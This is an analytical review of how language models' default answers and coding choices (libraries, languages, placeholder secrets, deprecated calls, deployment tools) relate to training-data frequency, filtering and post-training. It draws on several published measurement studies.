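Parikh's Census shows how to measure defaults cheaply. Its October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts. Ninety-five of the prompts name a category, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and the other is "Pick a word." Each model receives each prompt eight times in separate conversations, without a system prompt and at a requested temperature of 1, except for a few models that left the service before the list of prompts grew. Parikh made 78,708 calls, and 99.5% returned a usable answer.

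Because the answers are single words, a program can count them by exact match. It converts each reply to lower case, removes punctuation and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It also merges plurals and spelling variants. No second model has to judge whether two answers are similar. In an earlier pilot, Parikh compared longer replies with a similarity measure, and the wordiness and formatting of ernie-4.5's replies made it look like a clear outlier in content. Its one-word answers were fairly conventional.

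"Oak" makes up 95% of all answers to the tree prompt, and "serendipity" makes up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word." These shares are pooled across all the models, which isn't the same as the modal share for one model. A pooled share of 46% could mean that every model says "serendipity" about half the time, or that about half the models always say it.

To compare individual models, Parikh uses a score called answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of the other 104. For a single answer, it is

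$$s=-\log_2\frac{k+1}{N+V}$$

where k is the number of times the other models gave the same answer to that prompt, N is the total number of answers they gave to it, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models, including the one being scored. Because of the added 1, a word that no other model used gets a high score instead of an infinite one. Leaving out the model's own answers matters because otherwise a model that always repeated an odd word would make that word look more normal.

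As an invented example, suppose the other models gave 832 answers to the tree prompt, of which 790 were "oak" and 20 were "maple", with ten distinct answers in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits, and "maple" scores about 5.3 bits. A tree that no other model named would score about 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its valid answers, and each additional bit means its answers are typically half as likely among the other models. In the Census, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, 1.00, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, has the highest, 5.30.

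Surprisal doesn't measure how strong a model's own default is. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times, an observed modal share of 100%. Its surprisal is high because other models tended to say "cheddar", but a model that gave many different rare answers could score equally high. Parikh therefore also reports how many distinct answers each model gives per run.

To help separate the two cases, Parikh repeated all the prompts at a requested temperature of 0 and scored the new answers against the original answers at temperature 1. WizardLM-2's answers had varied a lot, and its score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model in the re-run. Much of its unusualness had come from sampling less likely words. Phi-4's score fell only to 3.32 bits, and it remained the most unusual model.

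For models that ignore the temperature setting, Parikh proposes an alternative measure based only on each model's most frequent answer in each category. WizardLM-2 scores 1.95 on this measure, and Claude Fable 5 scores 1.81, close to its original 1.76. We would expect this result if Fable 5 has stable but unusual defaults. With eight runs, though, the most frequent answer is uncertain when two words appear about equally often.

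Restricting answers to one word could itself create agreement, so Parikh also ran the category prompts without that instruction and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. "Oak" made up 94% of answers with the restriction and 95% without it. The shares for "rose" were 93% and 85%, and for "blue" 81% and 77%. The results differed mainly in categories whose answers are names. "Picasso" made up 59% of the one-word answers for a painter, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common choice in free replies, so a format that favours a famous single name can evidently change the default.

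The check supports the pooled results more than it supports individual models' scores, because the rank correlation between models' scores with and without the restriction was only 0.58. A similar check would be useful for code, where a model that names React in a one-word answer might still write a page without a framework.

The Census also uses only one wording for each category, so it can't show how much rephrasing the prompt would change the answers. Claude models, which are among its subjects, helped write the analysis code. However, Parikh has published the transcripts and scripts, so anyone can recount the answers or run the same prompts on a new model.

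### Sources of error

Many coding outputs don't fit any option. Ong and Vikati could identify a main tool in 2,073 of 2,430 responses, or 85%. In 136 of the other 357, the agent asked a clarifying question, and in 68 it asked for permission to proceed. The rest were mostly empty or mentioned no tool. Some requests produced more unlabelled responses than others. When asked to add feature flags, the agent wrote its own system in 55 of the 80 responses that could be labelled, or 69%. Another 55 responses could not be labelled. If none of those would have led to a home-made system, the share of all 135 responses would be 41%, and if all of them would have, it would be 81%. That range is wider than the published interval of 58% to 78%, which reflects only sampling error.

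A clarifying question may be the model's default response to a vague request, so it makes sense to count such questions as their own category and give the shares both with and without them. Technical failures need a separate count. Dai and Fan found a provider that reported its own errors inside a message marked as successful, so a script would record the error as an empty answer from the model.

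The labels can be wrong. Ong and Vikati had Claude Code label its own responses, then manually checked 50 of the responses it had labeled home-made. About 80% were programs built from scratch, and the rest were ambiguous. This kind of check takes little effort and is most useful when one category holds every response that doesn't match a known product.

System prompts make it hard to compare a model with a product built on it. Neither Parikh nor Twist and colleagues used one, so their results describe the model as programmers reach it through an API. Claude Code adds its own instructions, which Ong and Vikati list among the possible causes of its choices. A long system prompt doesn't always change the output. When Dai and Fan put up to 20,000 tokens of neutral text before their counting task on one service, none of the replies they checked changed. But instructions about how to write software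 are less neutral when the task involves choosing a library.

Researchers can't always control temperature. Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 had no working temperature setting. OpenAI's reasoning models return an error if a request includes the setting, while some models from other companies accept it and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the error disappears when the request goes through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The setting still has no effect, so a researcher can record a temperature of 0 that was never applied.

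Parikh, who also used OpenRouter, concluded that setting the temperature to 0 had no effect on 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Parikh tested whether answers became clearly less varied than at temperature 1. A model that already gives the same answer almost every time has little room to become less varied, so the setting may in fact work on some of the 47. This isn't a serious problem for measuring a default as users encounter it, but it rules out comparing the observed shares with frequencies in the training data as if the temperature had been 1.

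Reasoning settings have a similar effect. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without writing out reasoning first, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their usual reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off. A default measured in one mode may therefore not hold in the other.

Some providers also report the probability of each token, which can replace sampling. If a model names a framework in the first token of its answer, without reasoning beforehand, that token's probability is the share of answers naming the framework that repeated runs at temperature 1 would approach. Miller recommends this method when possible. In most responses to coding requests, however, the first token belongs to an introduction or a comment. The researcher could start the answer with "import" and read the probabilities of the next token, but they would apply only to answers that begin that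 way, which the model might rarely write on its own.

Token probabilities and written answers can therefore give quite different numbers for the same model. Parikh compared them in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published several stages of its training. In the base model, the answer most common among the 105 other models had on average 44% of the probability shared by about six leading candidates, but only 23% of the written answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the two figures were 58% and 54%. The probability measure leaves out answers outside the candidate list, while a base model's written continuation may not answer the question.

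## Why tutorial code weighs so heavily, and where it shows

A model's defaults may come from the text that most resembles the request. For programming requests, much of that text is probably tutorial-style code, meaning short, self-contained programs written to teach. These programs come with an explanation, skip most error handling, and have placeholders where a real program has settings. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of conversations about code between users and language models, gives "password", "API_KEY" and "insert_your_key" as typical placeholders for a secret key.

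Many answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fit the same description. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 Python questions whose accepted answers used at least one outside library. The median answer contained 16 lines of code and imported one outside library.

### Why tutorials resemble requests

Someone who asks a model for a program usually describes it in a sentence or two of everyday language and expects code in reply. Tutorials and answered questions also put a description before the code. In a repository, a file is more likely to have only a licence notice, or nothing at all, before the first import.

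Because of this difference, a small group of documents can dominate the conditional frequency. Suppose a corpus contains 900,000 web-server files from repositories and 30,000 web-server tutorials. A plain description of the program comes right before the code in 900 of the repository files (0.1%) and 12,000 of the tutorials (40%). Tutorials are then 3% of the web-server texts but 93% of those that look like a request. If most tutorials use Flask and most repositories use Django, training pushes the model towards Flask after such a description, even though Django is far more common overall.

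The direction of this effect seems fairly safe to assume, but its size in a real corpus is a guess. The effect should be weaker for a coding agent that has already read a project's files, because its context then looks much more like a repository.

### From raw counts to effective frequency

Models don't see code in the proportions in which it exists on GitHub. Developers delete some of it, repeat some of it, and add text that other models wrote. The effective frequency of a pattern is how often it occurs in what the model actually sees during training. For a pattern that occurs in n files, a rough formula is

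$$e = n \times d \times k \times r$$

where d is the share of those files left after the removal of duplicates, k is the share of the remainder that passes a quality filter, and r is the number of times the training run goes through them.

*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), citing Kandpal and colleagues, reports that models regenerate repeated text at disproportionately high rates. Removing duplicates reduces thousands of unchanged copies of a starter file to one. But the usual methods compare whole documents, so they keep a line that occurs in thousands of otherwise different programs. Removing duplicates therefore probably favours patterns that people retype from tutorials over files they copy.

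The filters are easiest to see in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters from the AI company Hugging Face, because its developers published their data and most of their settings. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) started with the 15 largest programming languages in a public code collection, about 450 billion tokens. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, rate samples of this code for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. For each language, they trained a small classifier on 500,000 of these ratings and used it to score the rest. They kept files that scored at least 3, or at least 2 for Java. The filtered dataset, Stack-Edu, has about 125 billion tokens, or 28% of the original.

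| Language | Before the filter (billion tokens) | After the filter (billion tokens) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23% |
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% |

There was more C++ than Python before the filter and less afterwards, although both had the same threshold. Java moved into first place, but its lower threshold makes that comparison unfair.

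Developers have a good reason to filter this way. In tests with partly trained models, training on the filtered code raised the share of C++ problems solved from 16.7% to 24.8%, and the share of Python problems from 20.7% to 25.6%. Code written to teach should pass the filter more often than most code, though a well-documented module from a serious project can also score highly.

Web pages made up more than half of SmolLM2's training data, and they were also filtered. One of the two web datasets, FineWeb-Edu, contains pages that a classifier judged educational. The classifier for the other, DCLM, learned what to keep from answers to instructions and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This filter comes close to selecting pages because they resemble an assistant's answers.

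Synthetic text adds to the teaching material. In the last stage of training, 4% of the mixture came from Cosmopedia v2, which contains 30 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a language model. Text like this can also pass one model's defaults on to another. If the model that wrote the textbooks nearly always used Flask, Flask would become more frequent in the new corpus even though no human programmer chose it.

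Repetition then increases the weight of whatever is left. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on 11 trillion tokens. A broad code collection of 250 billion tokens made up 10% of the first 6 trillion and apparently 20% of the next 2 trillion, which works out to four passes through the collection. Stack-Edu made up 24% of the final trillion, or nearly two passes. The team held back some of their best material for the end of training, where they expected it to have the most effect.

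In that final stage, SmolLM2's developers raised Python above its natural share of the data. The dedicated code examples in the fine-tuning data were 50,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Python. SmolLM2 therefore got extra Python in both its corpus and its post-training, the two causes Twist and colleagues suspected for the models they tested.

Fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples adds more tutorial-style text, because the answer to a coding request in these examples is often a short program with an explanation.

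It is unclear how well SmolLM2 represents the largest commercial models. Ben Allal and colleagues say that data selection influences small models especially strongly, and the developers of the leading models rarely publish their data filters or mixtures.

### How a filter can reverse an order

A filter can make the less common of two patterns the more common one. The example below uses invented counts for two ways of giving a web application its secret key. Careful programmers have the program read the key from the environment, which holds settings outside the code. Tutorials often put a placeholder key directly in the code so that readers can run it immediately.

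| Stage | Reads the key from the environment | Contains a placeholder | Placeholder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the raw collection | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| After removing duplicates | 5,000 | 2,500 | 33% |
| After a filter that keeps 20% of the first group and 60% of the second | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% |

The order reverses because the filter keeps placeholder files at three times the rate of the others, which outnumbered them only two to one before filtering. In general, a filter reverses the order of two patterns whenever the ratio of their survival rates is larger than the ratio of their counts. This can happen even if the filter's designers don't favour placeholders, because placeholders are common in well-explained code.

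Training in stages makes it less clear which version is most frequent. If a model trains four times on the 7,500 deduplicated files, then twice on the filtered set, its training includes the environment version 22,000 times and the placeholder 13,000 times, but the placeholder is more common in the final stage. Which one becomes the default depends on how much late training overrides early training, and counting files can't settle that. So even someone with the complete corpus would have to decide what "most frequent in the training data" means before testing the strong form of the frequency account.

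### Placeholder secrets

Placeholders turn up in generated programs, including supposedly finished ones. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at Invicti, which sells security scanners, had a range of models write 20,656 complete web applications. The prompts asked for production-ready code and varied the theme, framework and programming language. Of the resulting applications, 1,182 (5.7%) contained the string "supersecretkey".

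Secrets like this one can be dangerous because many web applications give each user a signed token at login, and anyone who knows the signing key can forge a token with an administrator's rights. In an online-ordering application that GPT-5 wrote, the signing key was "supersecretjwt", GPT-5's most common secret overall. Invicti showed how an attacker could use it to get into the administrator's pages. Login details also recurred, such as "admin@example.com" with the password "password".

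The 5.7% is a share of all the applications, which differed widely and may have included some that didn't need a key, so it doesn't show how often the most common key appears when an application sets one. Measuring the default would require taking only the applications that set a signing key and counting how many used each value. Anyone can do this, because Invicti has published the applications.

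According to Invicti, models reuse these secrets because their training code contains many examples of hard-coded ones. Invicti inferred this from the models' output and didn't count the strings in any training corpus. The inference is reasonable, and it could hold even if real keys outnumber placeholders. Public code does contain many real keys, and *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* cites a study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. But each real key is a different random string. If 90 files contain 90 different keys and ten files contain "supersecretkey", the placeholder is the most common value even though it appears in only 10% of the files.

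Invicti also found that each model had its own set of secrets it used most often, although several models shared "supersecretkey". As with the models that favoured their own provider's services, frequency in public code alone doesn't easily explain these differences. The placeholders also have an explanation that has little to do with frequency. A model asked for a complete project has to put something in the settings file, and users can at least see that an obvious dummy value needs replacing.

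### Outdated calls

Developers of software libraries mark some old functions as deprecated, which means programmers should stop using them because a later version may remove them. In 2021, for example, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq. Tutorials written before such a change usually stay online unchanged.

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models call deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 pieces of code in public repositories that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line. Most completions contained neither function. Of those that contained one, 25% to 37%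 used the deprecated function, depending on the model.

The models used old calls about as often as the collected code did (32%), but mostly because of how they were tested, not because they reproduced the frequencies in public code. The prompts came from that same code, in the same proportions, and the models usually continued each piece as its programmer had. They used the old call in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the prompt had originally led to an old call, but in only 9% to 18% when it had led to a new one. Any model that followed the context this closely would use old calls near one-third of the time overall.

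The gap between the two groups of prompts is better evidence, and it supports the version of the account based on conditional frequency. The replacement calls were about twice as common overall, yet the models wrote the deprecated call when the surrounding variables and functions were typical of older code. However, the test code was public, so the models may have seen some of it in training and remembered the next line.

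Results for individual libraries suggest that overall counts are a poor guide to what models produce. In SciPy, a library for scientific computing, about 14% of the collected code used deprecated calls, but the models used them in roughly 30% to 50% of the relevant completions. In scikit-learn, the figures were about 45% for the collected code and less than 20% for the completions. In PyTorch, the models used deprecated calls in 50% to 70% of the relevant completions. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that PyTorch had moved many functions without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gives little indication of which version to use.

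These counts come from code that was public when the researchers searched for it, which only approximates the training data. A model trained two years earlier would have been trained on a larger proportion of old calls. Still, of all the evidence on outdated calls, these counts come closest to measuring how often the pattern appears in training data.

Later work suggests that models can keep writing outdated code even when the prompt describes the change. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave eleven models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, and asked for example code. With only a short description, about 75% of the programs followed the change at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that 43% to 66%. Most of the models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were old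 by 2026, so current ones may do better.

Outdated habits explain only part of these failures. Among programs that didn't follow the described change at all, the most common problem was leaving out the function in question (42%), while 16% used the old call. The researchers didn't count how often any of the calls appear in a training corpus.

The best evidence for current models comes from version numbers. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave their 1,000 Stack Overflow questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to write each library's version in a comment next to its import. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions the ten models wrote were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 published versions. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3.

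The versions were also old. For every model, the median version it named came out between 9 and 31 months before the model's training data ended. For GPT-5.4 the gap was about 16 months. The shortest and longest gaps are less certain, because they belong to Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, whose developers don't publish a cutoff date. The researchers asked those models for the date, and a model can easily be wrong about it.

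Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that older versions have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and projects' dependency lists. A version released one month before the cutoff would appear in very few documents, however good it was. This explanation fits the lag, but it is again an inference, because they counted versions in the models' output and not in any corpus. Someone could check it fairly easily by counting how often each version number appears next to the library's name in an open corpus.

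The age of the tutorial material may add to the effect. Stack Overflow received around 183,000 questions a month in 2020 but no more than about 18,000 in any month of 2025, partly because programmers now ask language models instead. Recent library versions are therefore likely to be rarer in texts that look like a user's request than in repositories.

Some version numbers can't be copies of frequent ones. About 11% of the version labels didn't match any published release. For example, several models gave "4.8.0" for the image-processing library OpenCV, whose real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. Six models also named a NumPy version released after their stated cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models extrapolate from the usual pattern of version numbers. The NumPy result could also mean that some of the stated cutoff dates are wrong.

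The labels depended heavily on the requested format. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries when it had to write comments next to the imports, but for only 6% when asked for a separate file listing the dependencies. So 2.31.0 is the models' default answer to a direct question about the version, but GPT-5.4's default in a dependency file was to leave the version out.

### Uniform page design

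Generated web pages often look alike. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* reported that language models asked for a landing page without further guidance typically use the typeface Inter, a purple gradient on a white background, and very little animation. Anthropic calls the cause "distributional convergence", meaning that a model without other instructions samples from the most probable part of what it has learned.

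Anthropic's explanation is that safe designs, which work everywhere and offend nobody, dominate the web pages in the training data. It illustrates the pattern with a few example pages but doesn't count how often designs appear in a corpus or across repeated runs. This makes it the weakest of the three traces as evidence about frequency, though many people who use these tools will recognise the look.

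The explanation is also doubtful if it refers to the web as a whole. Inter may well be common, but it is hard to believe that most web pages, or even most landing pages, have purple gradients. The explanation is more plausible if it refers to conditional frequency, meaning how often a design appears in code that accompanies a description of a modern landing page, as in tutorials and template collections. A few popular templates could have a large influence there. Post-training could also produce the pattern, since people who compare two generated pages may prefer the one with a gradient. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to count typefaces and colours in an open corpus, separately for ordinary pages and for pages that come with an explanation, and compare both counts with the output of a base model trained on that corpus.

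Other features of generated pages that resemble tutorial code may have a different origin. Claude's chat application can display a web page next to the conversation, and Claude used to write each of these pages as one self-contained file, like a tutorial example. Anthropic attributes this to the application, which could properly display only single-file pages.

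## The languages, libraries and tools that models pick

Several research groups have given models requests that don't specify a library, programming language or outside service, and counted what the models use. The earliest studies gave short requests to models from 2024 or before, and those models mostly used long-established libraries. Newer studies let coding agents work in real projects, and those agents often choose recent tools or write the feature themselves.

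### Libraries in Python programs

Twist and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.2. In their first experiment, they gave each model 525 Python tasks and told it to use an external library without saying which. They collected three answers per task and counted a library as used if at least one answer imported it.

NumPy, pandas (for working with tables) and Matplotlib (for drawing charts) were the three most-used libraries for every model. No model used more than 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it.

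Twist and colleagues treat this as overuse, but a task can have several good solutions. Many programmers also import NumPy alongside pandas out of habit, so the models may be reproducing a very common pattern in human code. The instruction to use an external library could also have encouraged unnecessary imports, though the researchers got similar results when they made it stricter or looser.

The web-server request was one of five that asked for a project's initial code. Answers to two of the others hardly varied. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers, and for a program that collects data from websites, every answer used the Requests and Beautiful Soup libraries.

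To find out what the models were passing over, Twist and colleagues looked for similar libraries that were gaining stars on GitHub faster. (A star is roughly a public bookmark.)

| Kind of work | Most-used library | Share | Faster-growing alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation tasks | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Chart-drawing tasks | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% | Plotly (2013) | one task |
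| Web-server project | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed-computing project | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

In all four rows, the answers used the older library more often, as the frequency account predicts if code accumulates with age. But stars are only a rough guide to how much code uses a library, and Celery is an exception to the pattern. It is another option for distributed computing, dates from 2009 and has more stars than Dask, but only 0.4% of the answers used it. Programmers mostly use Celery to run background tasks for web applications, so Dask may still be more common in text that mentions "distributed computing". Testing that explanation would require counting such text.

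The 88% for Flask is an average over models that varied widely. GPT-3.5 and the four models with openly available weights used Flask in all 100 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Flask in 69% of answers and FastAPI in 23%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Flask in 39% and FastAPI in 48%. GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021 and those of the two Claude models in July 2024, so FastAPI's growing popularity may explain some of the difference between GPT-3.5 and the Claude models. It doesn't explain why the two Claude models, which have the same cutoff date, have different defaults.

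Temperature may account for some of the uniformity. Twist and colleagues ran every model at its standard temperature, which was 0.6 or 0.7 for the open models and 1 for the others. If a choice depends on a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises a 90% probability to about 96%.

### Python where another language would suit

In their second experiment, Twist and colleagues did not specify a programming language. They took problems from six published test sets, removed any that mentioned a language, and again collected three answers to each. The models used Python at least once for 90% to 97% of the problems, depending on the model.

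Five of the six sets gave nearly the same result. The exception was AixBench, whose problems have published solutions in Java. Python's figure fell to between 39% and 78% on that set, and both Claude models used Java for more problems than Python. Since none of the descriptions named a language, something else in them must have made Java more likely, perhaps terms that Java programmers use. One would expect this if models follow conditional frequency.

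The results for programming contests are harder to explain this way. Competitive programmers mostly use C++, so models that follow the most frequent pattern ought to answer contest problems in C++. But on CodeContests, a set of problems with published solutions in C++, Java and Python, the models used Python for at least 94% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used C++ most often, for 19.5% of the problems.

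The researchers then chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, because it runs slowly and handles parallel work inefficiently. One was a trading platform that has to react with very little delay. Seven of the eight models used Python most often for this project, and five of those used it in all 100 answers. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used Java in 63% of its answers and C++ in 30%.

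Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of eight models and five projects, and JavaScript was the most used in eight. Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety, never appeared. In their written recommendations for these projects, the models rarely ranked Python first. Some of the choices of Python are defensible, since a prototype is a reasonable response to a request for "initial code", and Python is good for prototypes.

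These figures are far too high for raw frequency to explain. Python did not have the most GitHub contributors of any language until 2024, and it made up 11% of the public code collection behind SmolLM2. A model that matched that proportion regardless of the prompt would use Python in about one answer in nine.

Twist and colleagues suspect that developers favour Python in the corpus or in post-training. Even if they don't, conditional frequency could raise Python's share, provided that explanations of programming problems use Python far more often than repositories do. If the default comes from post-training rather than conditional frequency, a base model given the same contest problems should write much less Python than the assistant built from it.

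### What Claude Code installs

None of those eight models worked as an agent. Amplifying's February 2026 study of Claude Code is much closer to how people currently use models. Ong and Vikati ran three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) in four small new projects, with 100 prompts such as "how do i deploy this?". Not every prompt suited every project, so they used 270 combinations of prompt and project. Each model ran every combination three times, giving 2,430 responses, of which 85.3% could be classified.

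Amplifying has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Improve how agents find, understand, and use your product* offers services to companies that make developer tools, and those companies have more reason to pay if agents' choices matter a lot and can be influenced. However, Amplifying has published the raw responses and the analysis code, so anyone can recount the responses.

Some categories had one dominant default. Among classifiable answers, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions for automatic testing in 94%, Stripe for payments in 91%, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and forms, for interface components in 90%. In other categories, the choice depended on the project. For deployment (putting an application online), Claude Code always chose Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects but chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python one.

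The model never picked a traditional cloud provider as its first choice for deployment, although any large corpus must contain many instructions for Amazon's cloud. Raw frequency doesn't predict this result, but a beginner's tutorial for a small web project may well use Vercel.

Claude Code also tended to choose newer tools, while the models in the earlier study kept to older ones. To test JavaScript programs, it picked Vitest 101 times and the older Jest seven times. To manage a web page's state (what is selected, what the user has typed), it picked Zustand 57 times and never picked Redux, which was the standard choice for years. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the models alone. Ong and Vikati tested mostly JavaScript projects, and one of those projects already used Vite, the build tool that Vitest runs on.

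Comparing models within the study avoids that problem. When asked to connect the same JavaScript project to a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its classifiable answers and Drizzle in the rest. Opus 4.5 chose Prisma in 40%, and Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Each figure rests on only about 15 answers, but a drop from 79% to zero is too large to be sampling noise. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 always used Celery for background jobs in the Python project, while Opus 4.6 never did.

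Ong and Vikati attribute these shifts to more recent training data. But they also assume that the three models share a base corpus, and Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for all three. If that date is right, newer documents in Opus 4.6's training data can't explain the shift from Prisma to Drizzle. Anthropic could have given recent code more weight in the later model, or post-training could have changed the default. Either way, the shift is weaker evidence for the frequency account than it first appears.

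### Home-made code

Amplifying has described its February data in opposite ways. Ong and Vikati's headline finding was that agents "build, not buy", but the July report says the February study "found a model that buys".

Both descriptions rest on the same figure. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of 2,073 classifiable answers, or 12%. Home-made code was therefore the most common label in the study, ahead of GitHub Actions with 152. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, because home-made code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories and GitHub Actions could appear in only one. In the other 88% of answers, Claude Code used something that already existed.

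The July description is therefore more accurate for the February data as a whole, although "buys" is a loose word for installing free software like PostgreSQL or Vitest. The February description holds for particular categories. Home-made code was the default for feature flags (69%) and user login (48%), and it narrowly led for live updates (21%).

For the July report, Amplifying gave the same prompts to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both wrote their own code considerably more often.

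| Model | Training data end | Home-made code, all categories | Home-made code, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

(The shares are of classifiable answers. Ong and Vikati's figures for the first three models are slightly lower because they divided by all responses.)

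The change is clearest in caching, which means storing results so that a program needn't compute them again. Asked to "add caching" to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 produced a plan to install Redis, a separate program that many applications use for this. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in the application's own memory, with an explanation that this was enough for a single process. Feature flags show no such trend, since all five models wrote their own in about two-thirds of the answers or more.

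Frequency in human code seems unlikely to explain this, because programmers would have had to start writing their own caches on a large scale in the five months between the two cutoff dates. Ong and Vikati suggested that Claude Code builds so much itself because its training data contain a lot of code written from scratch, but that was equally true of the earlier models.

The newer models' answers suggest more practical reasons. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and noted that Supabase, a commercial service, would need an account and keys that only the user could create. An agent can write and test a home-made version immediately. In 53 of its 163 home-made solutions, Fable 5 named a product that could replace its version later, either in the code or in the summary, and it named Redis in all 16 of its caches. The reason a model gives may not be what produced its choice, but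 training that rewards agents for finishing a task with working code would also favor home-made solutions.

Amplifying concludes that building more is a property of the model generation, because two models with the same cutoff were within a point of each other. Those models also come from the same company and probably had similar post-training, so we can't tell from the match which part of the training was responsible. Changes to Claude Code could also have contributed, since Amplifying ran the older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June.

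The overall percentage also depends heavily on the questions. In a separate Amplifying study with twelve mostly different categories, Opus 4.6 wrote its own code in 33% of its answers, compared with 13.7% here.

### Tools that agents mention but don't pick

An agent can fail to choose a tool that its training data covered well. Ong and Vikati therefore distinguished the main choice in each answer from tools the agent offered as alternatives or only mentioned. Redux was never the main choice, but Claude Code offered it as an alternative twice and mentioned it another 23 times. SendGrid, an email service, was the main choice seven times and an alternative 55 times. Netlify, a competitor of Vercel, was an alternative 67 times and never the main choice.

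A second company, Armature, found the same gap in a larger study of 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) summarises the results. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but no agent chose it. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, came up 194 times and was chosen four times.

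These gaps count against the idea that a model picks the name it has seen most often. They count less against the idea that it picks the product it has most often seen used, because a name can be common in text that recommends something else. Suppose 1,000 articles compare payment services, all of them mention PayPal, and 900 install Stripe in their example code. A model that learned from these articles would write Stripe in about 90% of its programs, even though PayPal's name is as common as any. A test of the frequency account should therefore count import lines and installation commands, because a search for a product's name would mostly measure how much people talk about it.

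Redux is still hard to explain, because it presumably appears in far more existing code than Zustand, including in import lines. Perhaps the texts that most resemble the prompts are recent tutorials for small projects, and these mostly use Zustand. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the result.

### When agents disagree

Armature found that, given identical tasks, the three agents all chose the same product in only 42% of cases, according to Pinggy. To add a voice assistant to an application, Claude Code used Twilio, Codex used OpenAI's own Realtime API and Cursor used Vapi.

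Armature also has a commercial stake in these numbers. *Armature*, its entry in the directory of the investor Y Combinator, says the company helps software makers optimise their products for agents, and Pinggy quotes Armature as saying that the research is part of its work on influencing what agents choose. The published results cover only 5,292 of the 16,893 sessions, and a Gemini model both validated the sessions and decided which product had won in each.

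Three agents with the same defaults could agree only 42% of the time by chance. Suppose each agent picks one product 75% of the time and spreads the rest of its picks thinly over many others. The chance that all three pick the leading product is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. We therefore can't tell from the 42% whether the agents' defaults differ without also knowing how often each agent repeats its own choice on the same prompt.

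When Ong and Vikati repeated a prompt three times with the same Claude model in the same project, all three runs chose the same tool in 73% of cases. The rate was 93% for automatic testing but only 40% for live updates. If Armature's tasks are similarly predictable, variation between runs explains only some of the disagreement between agents. But the two studies used different prompts, and harder choices would lower agreement both between runs and between agents.

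Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared two agents more directly. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.3) received the same 60 prompts in five projects, three times each, and made 1,452 picks. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven of twelve categories. In six of those seven it was home-made code, which is weak agreement because two home-made programs may have little in common. Grafana, for collecting logs, was the only named product that both agents chose most often.

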